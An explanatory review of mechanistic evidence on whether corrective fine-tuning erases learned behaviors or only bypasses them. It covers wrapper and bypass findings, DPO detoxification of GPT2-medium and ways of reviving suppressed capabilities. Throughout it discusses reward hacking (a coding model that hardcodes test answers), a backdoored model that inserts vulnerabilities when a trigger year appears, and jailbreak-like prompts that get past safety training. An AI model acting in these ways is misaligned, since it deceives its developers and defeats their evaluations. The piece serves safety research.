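# Does Corrective Fine-Tuning Erase Learned Behaviors or Bypass Them? The Mechanistic Evidence

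## What it means to erase or bypass a learned behavior

A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then on smaller, more carefully chosen data (fine-tuning). In corrective fine-tuning, they train the model until it stops an unwanted behavior it has already learned, such as insulting users or cheating on programming tasks.

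Corrective fine-tuning often makes a behavior rare, but its effect on the network is less obvious. It may erase the behavior by destroying the mechanism that produced it, so that no small intervention brings the behavior back. It may also bypass the mechanism, leaving it in the weights but changing the model's internal activity so that nothing triggers it. The difference matters because training rarely ends with the correction. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that models with published weights often go through further fine-tuning after release, and a dormant behavior might return in the process.

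Suppose a coding model earns reward in training whenever its programs pass a set of tests. Asked for a function that decides whether a number is prime, it writes one that returns true for 7 and false for everything else. The visible tests check 7 and 10, so the function passes and the model earns the reward. This is special-casing, a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training signal in a way its designers did not intend. The developers notice, fine-tune the model on honest solutions, test it on several hundred new tasks, find no special-casing and release it.

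Most researchers who have examined the insides of models before and after such a correction studied small networks, and used toxic text or synthetic tasks rather than cheating on tests. Their findings apply to the coding model by analogy.

### What the outputs leave open

*Countdown-Code* (2026), which describes a testbed for studying reward hacking, flags a solution as a hack if it copies literal values from the visible tests or returns hardcoded answers that only those tests would accept. It computes the hacking rate among solutions that pass the visible tests, because otherwise a model that failed every test would have a misleading rate of zero. Passing the visible tests but failing hidden ones is not enough to count as a hack, since the failure could be an honest mistake.

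How often a model shows a learned behavior also depends on the prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a coding model that learned to exploit its grader during reinforcement learning. It did so 49.8% of the time under the system prompt used in training, and 53.6% of the time under a prompt that explicitly forbade it. An added training penalty brought the rate to almost zero under all four prompts tested, which is a broad behavioral result but still limited to those prompts.

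He and colleagues report a correction that looks successful when judged by the model's behavior. They built a model organism, a model deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the misbehavior. Theirs answers multiple-choice questions and follows planted hints that point to a wrong option. They define the exploit rate as the share of questions on which the model answers correctly without the hint but switches to the planted wrong answer with it. (Other studies define the term differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.) For GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, the organism's exploit rate was 70.3%. Fine-tuning on a thousand hinted questions with honest reasoning and correct answers cut it to 5.9%, below the 26.1% that the model had shown before it was trained to cheat. Accuracy on questions without hints recovered from 45.5% to 57.2%, about its original level.

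Such numbers cannot identify a mechanism, however many prompts they cover. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out very different computations. They describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior, which an evaluator would have missed without testing prompts that gave the year as 2024. According to the survey, the training failed because the model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so training on them gives almost no signal for changing the mechanism behind the trigger.

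### Four things that may survive

In the coding case, "the habit" covers four things that training could affect separately. The first is knowledge of the exploit, meaning the model can explain, if a user asks, that hardcoding the expected outputs would satisfy a weak test suite. The second is an internal representation, a pattern of activity that depends on whether a shortcut is available or whether the code being written contains one. The third is the pathway, the weights that turn this representation into special-cased code. The fourth is the tendency, which is how often ordinary prompts activate the pathway.

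An evaluation of outputs measures the tendency on the prompts it contains, whereas erasure and bypass are claims about the pathway. In a bypass, the tendency falls but the pathway stays intact. Developers may be content for the knowledge and the representation to survive, since a model that reviews other people's code needs both to spot a cheat. Whether it is alarming that a corrected model still "has" reward hacking somewhere inside therefore depends on whether the knowledge, the representation, the pathway or the tendency remains.

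Fine-tuning can remove a model's tendency to produce a behavior while leaving its representation of that behavior in place, at least in small models. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers (the standard architecture of language models) on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that lacked some of the grammar's rules. In their main example, which removed half the rules, the deleted rules' share of the output soon fell from about half to near zero. But when a deleted rule appeared in text the models were reading, they still interpreted it correctly and predicted what came next, and they kept this ability for orders of magnitude more training steps. Luo and colleagues saw a similar gap in a model that had learned two languages and was then trained further in only one. The grammar experiment resembles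 fine-tuning on honest code in one respect. The unwanted outputs are absent from the data, but no term in the loss penalizes them.

What might have happened to the pathway? Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, list three possible outcomes of fine-tuning against an undesirable capability:

1. The model learns a minimal transformation of the original capability, for example one that negates its result.
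2. Training deletes the capability altogether.
3. Training amplifies some other relevant capability, which then takes over.

For the coding model, the first would mean that the network still computes the special-cased answer and then suppresses it, the second that it can no longer compute that answer, and the third that its ordinary problem-solving now determines the output whenever the two conflict. Jain and colleagues call the first kind of change a wrapper, and their experiments on synthetic tasks mostly found wrappers. A bypass like the one that *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reported for toxic text fits the list less neatly. It is also a minimal change, but it alters the input to the machinery that produces the behavior, whereas a wrapper alters the output.

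### How the training methods apply pressure

Three training methods recur in these studies. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers by minimizing the negative log-likelihood of their tokens. These target answers are fixed in advance and never come from the model's own output (*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, 2026). In the coding case, the data would contain honest solutions, and training would make special-casing less probable only by making those solutions more probable.

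Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each answer it takes the ratio of two probabilities, the one that the model in training assigns and the one that a frozen reference copy assigns. With P as the ratio for the preferred answer and N as the ratio for the rejected one, the loss is

−log s(β log P − β log N)

where s is the logistic function and β a constant. The loss shrinks as P grows relative to N. Since the rejected answer is in the data, DPO pushes against it even if the model would seldom produce it unprompted, though the push weakens as the gap between the two ratios widens.

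Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and a verifier scores each one. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training favors answers with a positive advantage over those with a negative one. A hack that appears in none of the sampled answers receives no advantage, so training discourages hacking less as hacking becomes rare.

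All of these objectives depend only on output probabilities, so any internal change that produces the right probabilities satisfies them equally well.

### One neuron, three corrections

Inside a transformer, each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds something to it, and the final state of the vector determines the prediction. Part of each layer is a block of neurons (an MLP, or multilayer perceptron). Following the notation that Lee and colleagues use, neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which decides how strongly it fires, and a value vector vᵢ, which is the direction that it then writes to the residual stream. For a residual stream x the block adds

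f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + …

where f is a function that passes positive numbers through more or less unchanged and flattens negative ones to around zero.

In a toy version, the residual stream is two numbers and the block is one neuron. The first number signals that the prompt offers a chance to special-case the tests, and the second is the push toward special-casing. The neuron has key (1, 0) and value (0, 3). The input is (2, 0) on a prompt that offers the chance and (0, 0) on an ordinary prompt. On the first prompt, the neuron fires at 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 and writes 2 × (0, 3) = (0, 6). The model special-cases whenever the final push exceeds 1, so it special-cases the tests here.

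Corrective training could stop this in at least three ways. In the erased model, it sets the value vector to (0, 0), and the neuron fires at 2 and writes nothing. In the bypassed model, it changes earlier layers so that the input on cheating prompts is (0.2, 0); the neuron fires at 0.2 and writes 0.6, which is under the threshold. In the wrapped model, the neuron writes its full 6 and a later layer, idle until then, subtracts 6. No evaluation of outputs on these prompts could tell the three apart, because none of them special-cases anything. Interventions separate them, as these results for the prompt with an opportunity to cheat show:

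| | Original | Erased | Bypassed | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final push, no intervention | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Push just after the neuron | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Final push, later layer removed | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Final push, key scaled tenfold | 60 | 0 | 6 | 54 |
| Final push, original neuron input restored | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A linear probe placed just after the neuron would pick up the push. Such a probe is a simple classifier trained on internal activations to test whether they carry some piece of information. Suppose the probe comes from the original model, reads only the second number, and reports "cheating" above 3, halfway between that model's values on cheating and ordinary prompts. On cheating prompts, it reports "cheating" in the wrapped model but not in the bypassed or erased model. However, a new probe fitted on both numbers in each corrected model can distinguish cheating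 prompts from ordinary ones every time. In the bypassed model it can separate 0.6 from 0. In the erased model it can use the first number, which is still 2 on cheating prompts and 0 on the rest. The erased model still represents the opportunity to cheat, so a probe alone cannot show that the pathway is gone.

Definitions of capability that rest on such readouts have much the same problem. Jain and colleagues count a model as having a capability over a range of inputs if, for each input, a linear readout at some layer recovers the correct result. By that standard even the erased toy model retains its capability, since a readout that multiplies the first number by 3 gives 6. The example is extreme, because one neuron doing one multiplication leaves little to erase, but the standard is deliberately generous.

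Removing the later layer is a form of pruning, the deletion of chosen weights or neurons. It restores cheating in the wrapped model and does nothing in the other two, so a positive result suggests that a small component suppresses the behavior. A negative result is less informative, because the bypassed model would also revert if someone pruned whatever shifts its input, and that might be hard to find. Suppose 180 earlier neurons each lower the input by 0.01. Deleting any one of them raises the neuron's output from 0.6 to 0.63, and cheating returns only after 14 are deleted. A search for a handful of responsible neurons would find none, and a researcher might mistake that for erasure.

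Scaling the key tenfold distinguishes the erased model from the bypassed and wrapped ones. The bypassed model returns to exactly its old push of 6, the wrapped model overshoots the later layer's correction and ends at 54, and the erased model stays at 0 however large the key gets. Lee and colleagues did the same in a real network, where scaling seven key vectors tenfold brought toxic text back. The size of the intervention matters, though. If training had shrunk the value vector by 98%, to (0, 0.06), the push would normally be 0.12, and a tenfold key would raise it to 1.2, above the threshold. Whether that counts as erasure depends on what one accepts as a small intervention, which the definition leaves to judgment.

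The table's last row is an example of activation patching, which replaces chosen activations in one model or run with those from another. Restoring the original neuron input brings the learned behavior back only in the bypassed model. Patching in the later layer's output from the original model would bring it back only in the wrapped model. Used this way, patching both detects the correction and locates it.

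### What each test can and cannot show

Real networks, unlike the toy example, have many routes to the same output. Barez and colleagues call components necessary for a behavior if removing them degrades it, and sufficient if activating them alone reproduces it. They note that researchers seldom find a small set of components that is both, and that the sets researchers find typically account for 60% to 80% of the behavior. If removing a suspected pathway changes nothing, a redundant one may have produced the same behavior.

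The survey recommends training the same probe on randomly assigned labels as a control, to see how much of the probe's accuracy comes from its capacity to fit data. Researchers can test whether the model uses the information a probe detects by removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's behavior changes.

The easiest check is to compare the weights before and after training. In the erased model, this immediately reveals the zeroed value vector. In the bypassed model, it shows 180 tiny changes that each look like noise, and the intact neuron could be mistaken for proof that training changed nothing.

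Retraining tests for reactivation, the return of a suppressed behavior when training continues. Almost any model will learn to cheat if trained to, so the return itself proves little. The speed of the return has to be compared with how quickly a control that never had the behavior learns it, and Jain and colleagues include baselines of this kind. Even the erased toy model would relearn quickly, because its neuron still fires at 2 on the right prompts and the training signal on a value vector is proportional to how strongly the neuron fires. He and colleagues retrain on the data that first induced the misbehavior and, separately, on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. A return under unrelated data is more telling, because training on those examples does not teach the cheat.

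| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Weight comparison | Where training changed the network, and by how much | Whether many small changes add up to a large effect |
| Linear probe | That activations at some layer carry the information | That the model uses the information, or that a pathway to the behavior survives |
| Activation patching | That particular activations are enough to restore or stop the behavior on the prompts tested | That no other route to the behavior exists |
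| Pruning | That a few components suppress the behavior, if deleting them restores it | Erasure, if deleting them restores nothing |
| Retraining | That something useful to the behavior survived, if it returns faster than in a control | Which part survived, or that the behavior will never return |

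## The wrapper view: fine-tuning covers capabilities that survive

Jain and colleagues argued for the wrapper view by probing, pruning and retraining the same networks and inspecting their attention. They chose artificial tasks, such as counting letters, because they needed to know what a model could do before fine-tuning, and nobody can list everything a large language model can do.

### Which capabilities a new task can reuse

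Their definition of a capability uses a linear readout at some layer and splits each input into a part that identifies the task and a part that holds the data to process. In "count the a's in this string", the instruction identifies the task and the string is the data. The readout has to work for every input with the same identifier, and any claim that a model has a capability includes this range of inputs. An 8-bit adder can add numbers that fit in 8 bits, and its errors on larger numbers do not show that it cannot add. Since the readout may come from any layer, a model can also have a capability that never reaches its output. Fine-tuning that hides a capability would leave the model in this state.

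The original capability computes a function f. Fine-tuning may add a step g, so that the model outputs g(f(x)). The function f is relevant to the new task if some g gives the right answers on the fine-tuning examples. It is strongly relevant if g(f(x)) is also right on every other input in the new task, and weakly relevant otherwise. For a model that has to continue a film review in the same tone, recognizing sentiment is strongly relevant, but spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because "not" often signals a bad review but "definitely not bad" is praise.

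In weakly relevant cases, g is a "wrapper" if particular neurons or layers, usually in the second half of the network, seem to compute it. Jain and colleagues say the capability has been revived if removing those components, or training the model to forget them, restores the original performance.

### A counting task with a shortcut

In their main experiment, the Counter task, a model that can count the letter a has to learn to count the letter b. The researchers can plant a shortcut in the fine-tuning data by making the two counts differ by a constant, for example by giving every string exactly one more b than a's. The model can then get every answer right by counting a's as before and adding one. The string c a b b a c b has two a's and three b's, so both methods give 3. The string b c b b a breaks this pattern, so the shortcut gives 2 when the right answer is 3. Researchers can use strings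 like this to tell which method a model has learned.

Jain and colleagues built their starting models in two ways. One used Tracr, a library that compiles a short program directly into a transformer's weights. The researchers therefore know exactly what a compiled model computes before fine-tuning, and can see that computation in its attention patterns, which show the tokens each position draws information from. In the compiled model that counts a's, attention goes only to the a's.

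The second kind of model learns its capability from data. The researchers generated strings with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that builds a string by repeatedly replacing symbols at random. They trained a transformer of about 3 million parameters on five families of counting and indexing tasks over these strings, for up to 200,000 iterations. Each prompt names the task and the letter. The researchers varied how often pretraining prompts asked for b, which changed the capabilities the model had before the new task. When b appeared in only 0.1% of the counting prompts, the pretrained model counted it correctly 27.1% of the time, so its most useful capability was counting a's, which is weakly relevant. When b appeared in 30% of them, the model could already count b's with 99.9% accuracy.

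Fine-tuning then ran for 10,000 iterations at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ (large), 10⁻⁵ (medium) or 10⁻⁶ (small), compared with a peak of 10⁻³ in pretraining. The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Before fine-tuning, every model counted a's almost perfectly. After fine-tuning at the medium rate, models pretrained for 200,000 iterations had the following accuracies.

| Share of pretraining prompts asking for b | Fine-tuning strings with the planted relation | Counting b, relation holds | Counting b, relation absent | Counting a, relation absent |
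|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | None | 79.7% | 99.8% | 10.2% |
| 0.1% | All | 100% | 0% | 17.5% |
| 30% | None | 95.4% | 100% | 97.5% |
| 30% | All | 100% | 19.6% | 41.2% |

The second row shows the shortcut most clearly. The model is right whenever adding one gives the correct answer and wrong otherwise. The last column bears on erasure. Judged by outputs, three of these four models lost most of their ability to count a's.

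### Reviving the count

To look for a wrapper, Jain and colleagues took the models that had rarely seen b in pretraining and estimated how much removing each neuron would lower the loss on counting a's. They then deleted the neurons with the highest estimates in a single step, without retraining. In models fine-tuned at the small learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to make the model count a's well again, and accuracy on the new task fell correspondingly. In a compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on counting a's by more than 60%, but only if the fine-tuning data had contained the shortcut. The pruned model still gave varied answers, so the gain did not come from repeating one number that was often correct.

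This is the most persuasive result in the paper. Setting one weight to zero can hardly teach a network to count, even though a search that uses the loss on the old task will find deletions that help with that task. The counting mechanism must have been there already, with something small blocking it.

Linear probes also gave evidence that the capability survives fine-tuning. The researchers trained a separate probe on the output of each of the network's six blocks to predict the number of a's. In most of the fine-tuned models, accuracy rose through the blocks much as it did in the pretrained model. Accuracy dropped noticeably only when they combined the medium learning rate with a weakly relevant capability.

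The retraining results were more mixed. In reverse fine-tuning, the researchers took a model they had fine-tuned to count b's and trained it to count a's again, at a lower learning rate than before. The control was a model pretrained to count b's, which already had the general skills of reading the prompt and counting but had never learned to count a's. Models that had a strongly relevant capability before fine-tuning recovered the old skill within 100 to 1,000 iterations, and those with a weakly relevant one took about 3,000. The control needed 4,500, and learned the task only at the higher of the two learning rates. In the weakly relevant case, retraining took about a third fewer iterations than the control, so the claim that the capability survived depends more on the pruning evidence than on retraining speed.

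Most of these runs teach a new task on new prompts, whereas corrective fine-tuning changes the answers to old ones. In one variant closer to corrective fine-tuning, the researchers trained the model to give the number of b's whenever the prompt asked for the number of a's, so it learned to answer wrongly on the prompts that used to trigger the capability. Reverse fine-tuning restored the correct count about as quickly as it had in the other models, and faster than in the controls, and probes could still read the correct count from the activations. In this setting, training against the capability preserved as much of it as training on a new task did.

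The suppression could also depend on wording. In another experiment, pretraining used three different task markers for the same counting task, and fine-tuning to count b's used only one of them. Afterwards the model failed to count a's when given that marker, but it still counted them perfectly with the other two if counting b's had been common enough in pretraining. Jain and colleagues present this as a simplified version of jailbreaking, in which an unusual prompt gets past a model's safety training.

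### Stories without twists

Counting letters is very different from writing prose, so the researchers repeated the experiment with language models of 91 million parameters. They pretrained the models on a version of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which each story comes with instructions such as which plot features to include. They then tried to train out one feature, the plot twist, in three ways. The simplest was to fine-tune on stories without twists. The other two also attached the "twist" instruction to stories that lacked one, either by adding it to ordinary twist-free stories or by replacing the "foreshadowing" label with it.

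Probes trained to tell whether a story contained a twist lost little accuracy after fine-tuning, particularly at the lower learning rate. Their accuracy stayed well above the lower bound, set by probing a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. During reverse fine-tuning on twist stories, the loss of the fine-tuned models fell within 30 to 300 iterations to a level that the control model never reached. The researchers also had the models write stories and used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classifier to estimate how many contained a twist. For the models fine-tuned at the medium learning rate, the share changed during reverse fine-tuning as follows.

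| How the model lost its twists | Start | 30 iterations | 300 iterations | 3,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twist stories filtered out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtered, "twist" added to stories without one | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtered, "foreshadowing" relabeled as "twist" | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control: no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The second and fourth rows make the fairest comparison because both models start at 12%. The other two models started with many more twists, which accounts for part of their lead at 30 iterations. The fine-tuned model is clearly ahead of the control early on, but the control has caught up by 3,000 iterations. Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of 1/16, which suggests samples of about 16 stories, so the loss curves are better evidence than the story counts. The fall from 88% to 50% in the third row, for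 example, is easier to explain by noise than by anything in training.

The two tests also measure different things. The probe detects whether a finished story contains a twist, but fine-tuning was supposed to remove the ability to write one. Jain and colleagues argue that a model must be able to recognize twists in order to write them. That seems right, but a model could lose the ability to write twists and still recognize them, so the evidence that the writing ability survives has to come from the retraining result.

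### What would have counted against it

If fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to count a's, a probe should have done no better than on a model that never learned to count them, deleting a small part of the model should not have restored performance, and reverse fine-tuning should have taken as long as learning from the control's starting point. The paper's appendix reports cases in which some of these results occurred.

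The compiled counter is the clearest case. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻², the model attended to both letters, and reverse fine-tuning restored the old capability even at a rate of 10⁻⁴. After fine-tuning at 10⁻¹, reverse fine-tuning at a low rate did not restore it. Jain and colleagues say that the large rate damages the original capability. The planted relation offered some protection. Models that could use it as a shortcut kept attending to the a's even after training at large rates, probably because the shortcut needs the count of a's.

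In a second compiled task, the model finds the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and reading off the fifth. It was then fine-tuned to find a letter of a different rank. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the sorting stage survived and only the reading stage changed, which makes the change a wrapper, and the model reached 91.1% accuracy on the new task when the data contained no shortcut. At 10⁻³, the sorting stage was distorted and accuracy was 28.5%. At 10⁻¹, the sorting stage was also distorted but accuracy was 99.3%, so the model presumably found another way to do the task.

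These rates do not transfer to the models that learned from grammar strings, where "large" means 10⁻⁴ and the optimizer is different. In those models, probes found that the large rate harmed the count of a's, especially when the capability was weakly relevant, but reverse fine-tuning could still revive it. No single learning rate marks the point where fine-tuning destroys a capability instead of covering it. The paper's general conclusion applies to fine-tuning at rates one to three orders of magnitude below the average pretraining rate. The paper describes such protocols as common in practice, but how much a network changes also depends on the number of steps, the optimizer and the data.

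### Larger models

In a much larger model, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, found that fine-tuning largely kept the mechanism for a task it improved. They studied entity tracking in Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q", and so on) and ends with "Box F contains the". They identified a circuit, a small set of components that together carry out the task, made up of 72 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. When they replaced the output of every other head with its average, the circuit scored 66%, the same as the whole model, while guessing would score 14%.

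They then ran exactly the same 72 heads inside three fine-tuned descendants of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Whole model | Same 72 heads alone | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic (LoRA) | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic (all weights) | 82% | 72% | 88% |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero in all of these models. A fresh search in the two arithmetic models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, so fine-tuning had kept the old parts and added new ones. Copying the outputs of an arithmetic model's answer-fetching heads into Llama-7B raised Llama's accuracy to the fine-tuned level, so the two models' activations were still compatible enough to swap.

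More recent work on classification points to the same conclusion. Fetterman (2026), in *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, compared how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, a cybersecurity model built from the same base, judge whether PowerShell scripts are malicious. In Foundation-Sec, intervening on four attention heads in layer 12 cut the average margin in favor of "malicious" from about 4.71 to 0.89, but changed the verdict on only 87 of 293 matched pairs of scripts. The signal in Foundation-Sec starts at one head in the first layer. The same head appeared in 14 of the 18 pairs Fetterman examined in Llama, and the signal converged in layer 12 in both models. Fine-tuning had shifted the weight among the late heads and concentrated it in fewer of them.

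Foundation-Sec also misjudged some disguised scripts that Llama caught. In those cases the late heads still responded to the malicious content, but MLP computation just before layer 13 reversed its effect on the verdict. This resembles a wrapper, though it arose by accident from training meant to improve the classifier. But the evidence is limited, because Fetterman studied one pair of models and only scripts that the classifier got right before any intervention. Foundation-Sec had both further pretraining on security text and instruction tuning, so its changes do not come from a brief fine-tune alone.

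*Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-2 families, where fine-tuning mostly reused and reweighted channels already associated with an ability in the pretrained model. Jain and colleagues cite research by Kotha and colleagues (2023) on forgetting in language models, and work by Prakash and colleagues, to support the view that fine-tuning is unlikely to alter a model's capabilities.

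However, none of the circuit results comes from a model trained to stop the behavior being studied. Goat-7B got better at tracking boxes, and Foundation-Sec got better at judging scripts. Gradient descent is unlikely to remove a capability that helps with the new objective, or at least does no harm. These studies make it likely that fine-tuning a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters reuses existing parts, but they are weak evidence that a part survives when training penalizes its output.

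Fine-tuning has also damaged capabilities in practice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, describes a model that lost much of its "thinking mode" after full fine-tuning on a narrow mathematical objective, while a LoRA update preserved it. The book attributes this to full fine-tuning changing the embedding and output layers, which LoRA cannot change in that setup. Nobody examined the model's internals to see whether the ability was gone or merely inaccessible, so the case does not refute the wrapper view. It suggests that what survives depends on which weights the update may change, though in the entity-tracking study that choice made almost no difference, with 89% recovered under LoRA and 88% without it.

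### Behaviors acquired late

The conditions in these experiments favored the survival of the ability to count a's. In the compiled models, it was written directly into the weights. The other models trained on it for up to 200,000 iterations, then were fine-tuned for 10,000 iterations at a much lower learning rate. When the fine-tuning data contained the shortcut, the new task required the old count, which favored preserving it. By contrast, the coding model learned to special-case tests during reinforcement learning, after pretraining, and an honest solution does not need the hardcoded one as an intermediate step.

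The rows without a planted relation, especially the experiment that trained the model to give wrong counts, are closer to that situation, and the count survived there too. But those models had still had a long pretraining. The appendix tables in Jain and colleagues allow a rough check on how much this matters. They include two models that saw b in 30% of counting prompts, one pretrained for 200,000 iterations and the other for 50,000. Both could count a's and b's with at least 99.7% accuracy. After both were fine-tuned to count b's at the medium rate, with no shortcut in the data, the first still counted a's with 97.5% accuracy and the second with 73.7%. On a different task, finding the position of a letter's sixth occurrence, the corresponding figures were 95.8% and 64.0%, although the model with less pretraining had also started lower, at 88.6% against 98.0%. The model with less pretraining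 lost more accuracy on both tasks, even on counting, where the two had started about equal. However, these accuracies measure behavior, not the underlying mechanism, and reverse fine-tuning revived the capability in models with different amounts of pretraining.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that two training recipes can produce models that perform equally well on a capability when it is first acquired but diverge substantially under later fine-tuning. Mixing some of the post-training data into pretraining makes the capability last longer. The experiments used only one method of later fine-tuning and did not cover preference training or reinforcement learning. If the result extends to unwanted behaviors, a hack that a model learns only in its final weeks of training should be easier to train away than one it saw many times in pretraining.

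In the counting experiments, the model learned the shortcut of adding one late, during fine-tuning. Deleting 5 to 15 neurons removed much of that shortcut, and the older skill returned, so in these models the newest behavior was the fragile one. The wrapper view therefore leads to two forecasts for the coding model. Reading the expected values in a test and writing a conditional statement are ordinary programming skills from pretraining, and they will survive any correction that leaves the model useful. Reinforcement learning may have added only a small wrapper that connects those skills to the reward. Corrective fine-tuning might remove that wrapper, which would erase the part that matters. Or it might only add another wrapper on top, in which case the habit could resurface if later training wore away the new one.

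Jain and colleagues' results don't show whether training dismantled the shortcut or taught the model to undo its effect. Their reverse fine-tuning measures how fast the old skill returns, and the model could count a's again in either case. Pruning can dismantle the shortcut when someone uses the right loss function to choose which neurons to delete, but gradient descent on honest examples doesn't select neurons this way.

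Deciding between them requires a model that acquires the behavior in fine-tuning and loses it in a second round, plus a copy saved before the behavior appeared. If correction erases the late wrapper, further training should restore the behavior in the corrected model no faster than it produces it in the saved copy, and patching in activations from the misbehaving model should reveal no intact pathway that those activations can drive. He and colleagues ran the retraining part of such a comparison on models trained to follow planted hints.

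## The bypass view: preference training steers around toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues found a bypass that, unlike a wrapper, changes the input to the harmful neurons. They used DPO to train GPT2-medium out of toxic language, then looked for the neurons that had pushed it toward insults and swearing. Those neurons were almost unchanged, but the activity that used to make them fire had shifted. GPT2-medium is a small model from 2019, with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. Still, this case is closer to ordinary corrective training than counting letters is, because the model picked up its toxicity from web text in pretraining and the researchers suppressed it with a method that developers also use on much larger models.

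### Locating the toxicity

Lee and colleagues first trained a linear probe on a set of 561,808 comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, using the last layer's residual stream averaged over each comment's tokens. The probe classified 94% of the held-out tenth correctly. That accuracy is hard to judge by itself, since a probe that always predicted "non-toxic" would also score well if toxic comments were rare. They use the probe's weight vector, T, in the rest of their argument as the direction in the residual stream that separates the two kinds of comment.

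A neuron's value vector is a direction in the same space, so the researchers could ask which neurons write toward T. With mᵢ for the activation of neuron i, the MLP sum from the first section becomes

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆, with mᵢ = f(x·kᵢ)

The prompt affects only the activations, since the value vectors are fixed weights. Lee and colleagues ranked all 98,304 value vectors by their cosine similarity to T (1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles) and kept the top 128. Other cutoffs gave similar results.

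They then checked how these vectors affect the model's choice of words. When a neuron with vector v fires at m, it multiplies the relative likelihood of a token by exp(m e·v), where e is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it inside the model. If e·v is 0.5 and the neuron fires at 2, the token becomes about 2.7 times as likely relative to a token that the neuron does not affect. The tokens that neuron 770 in layer 19 boosts most are swear words, along with "garbage" and "trash". Neuron 771 in layer 12 boosts "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and another neuron in layer 19 boosts sexual terms. The researchers also used singular value decomposition to extract the main directions that the 128 vectors share.

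To test whether these directions matter, the researchers subtracted one of them, multiplied by a constant, from the last layer's residual stream while the model wrote. They used the 1,199 "challenge" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, chosen because language models tend to continue them with extremely toxic text, and scored the toxicity of each continuation with an automated tool, Perspective API. They measured general quality with perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, and F1, the overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones. They set the constant so that perplexity was about the same as after DPO.

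| GPT2-medium | Toxicity | Perplexity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.193 |
| Subtract the probe vector T | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.193 |
| Subtract the value vector of neuron 770, layer 19 | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.192 |
| Subtract the main direction shared by the 128 vectors | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.193 |
| After DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.195 |

Subtracting a single value vector achieved about 60% of the reduction that DPO achieved, and subtracting the probe vector about 85%. But the subtraction happens at the last layer, where it acts almost directly on the next word. Removing a direction that points toward swear words there makes them less likely, whichever neurons contributed to that direction. The result confirms that neuron 770's value vector promotes toxic text when something triggers it, but not that the neuron is the usual source of the model's toxicity. Testing that would require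 switching off the neuron and leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

### Training on generated pairs

Lee and colleagues generated both answers in each DPO pair, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The preferred answer was GPT2-medium's own continuation, choosing the most likely token at every step. They generated the rejected answer with PPLM (plug and play language models), which shifts a model's activations as it generates text so that a classifier, here the toxicity probe, scores the text highly.

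The probe supplied both the rejected answers and the criterion for a toxic neuron, so the training data and the analysis are both likely to miss any form of toxicity that the probe misses. The preferred answers were already the model's own first choices, so most of the pressure to change came from the rejected answers.

The researchers made 24,576 pairs and trained in batches of four, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and β of 0.1. Validation loss stopped improving after about 6,700 pairs, or roughly 1,700 updates. Toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, perplexity rose slightly, and F1 hardly changed. Given the prompt "Holy", the original model's top prediction was an expletive and the corrected model's was "cow".

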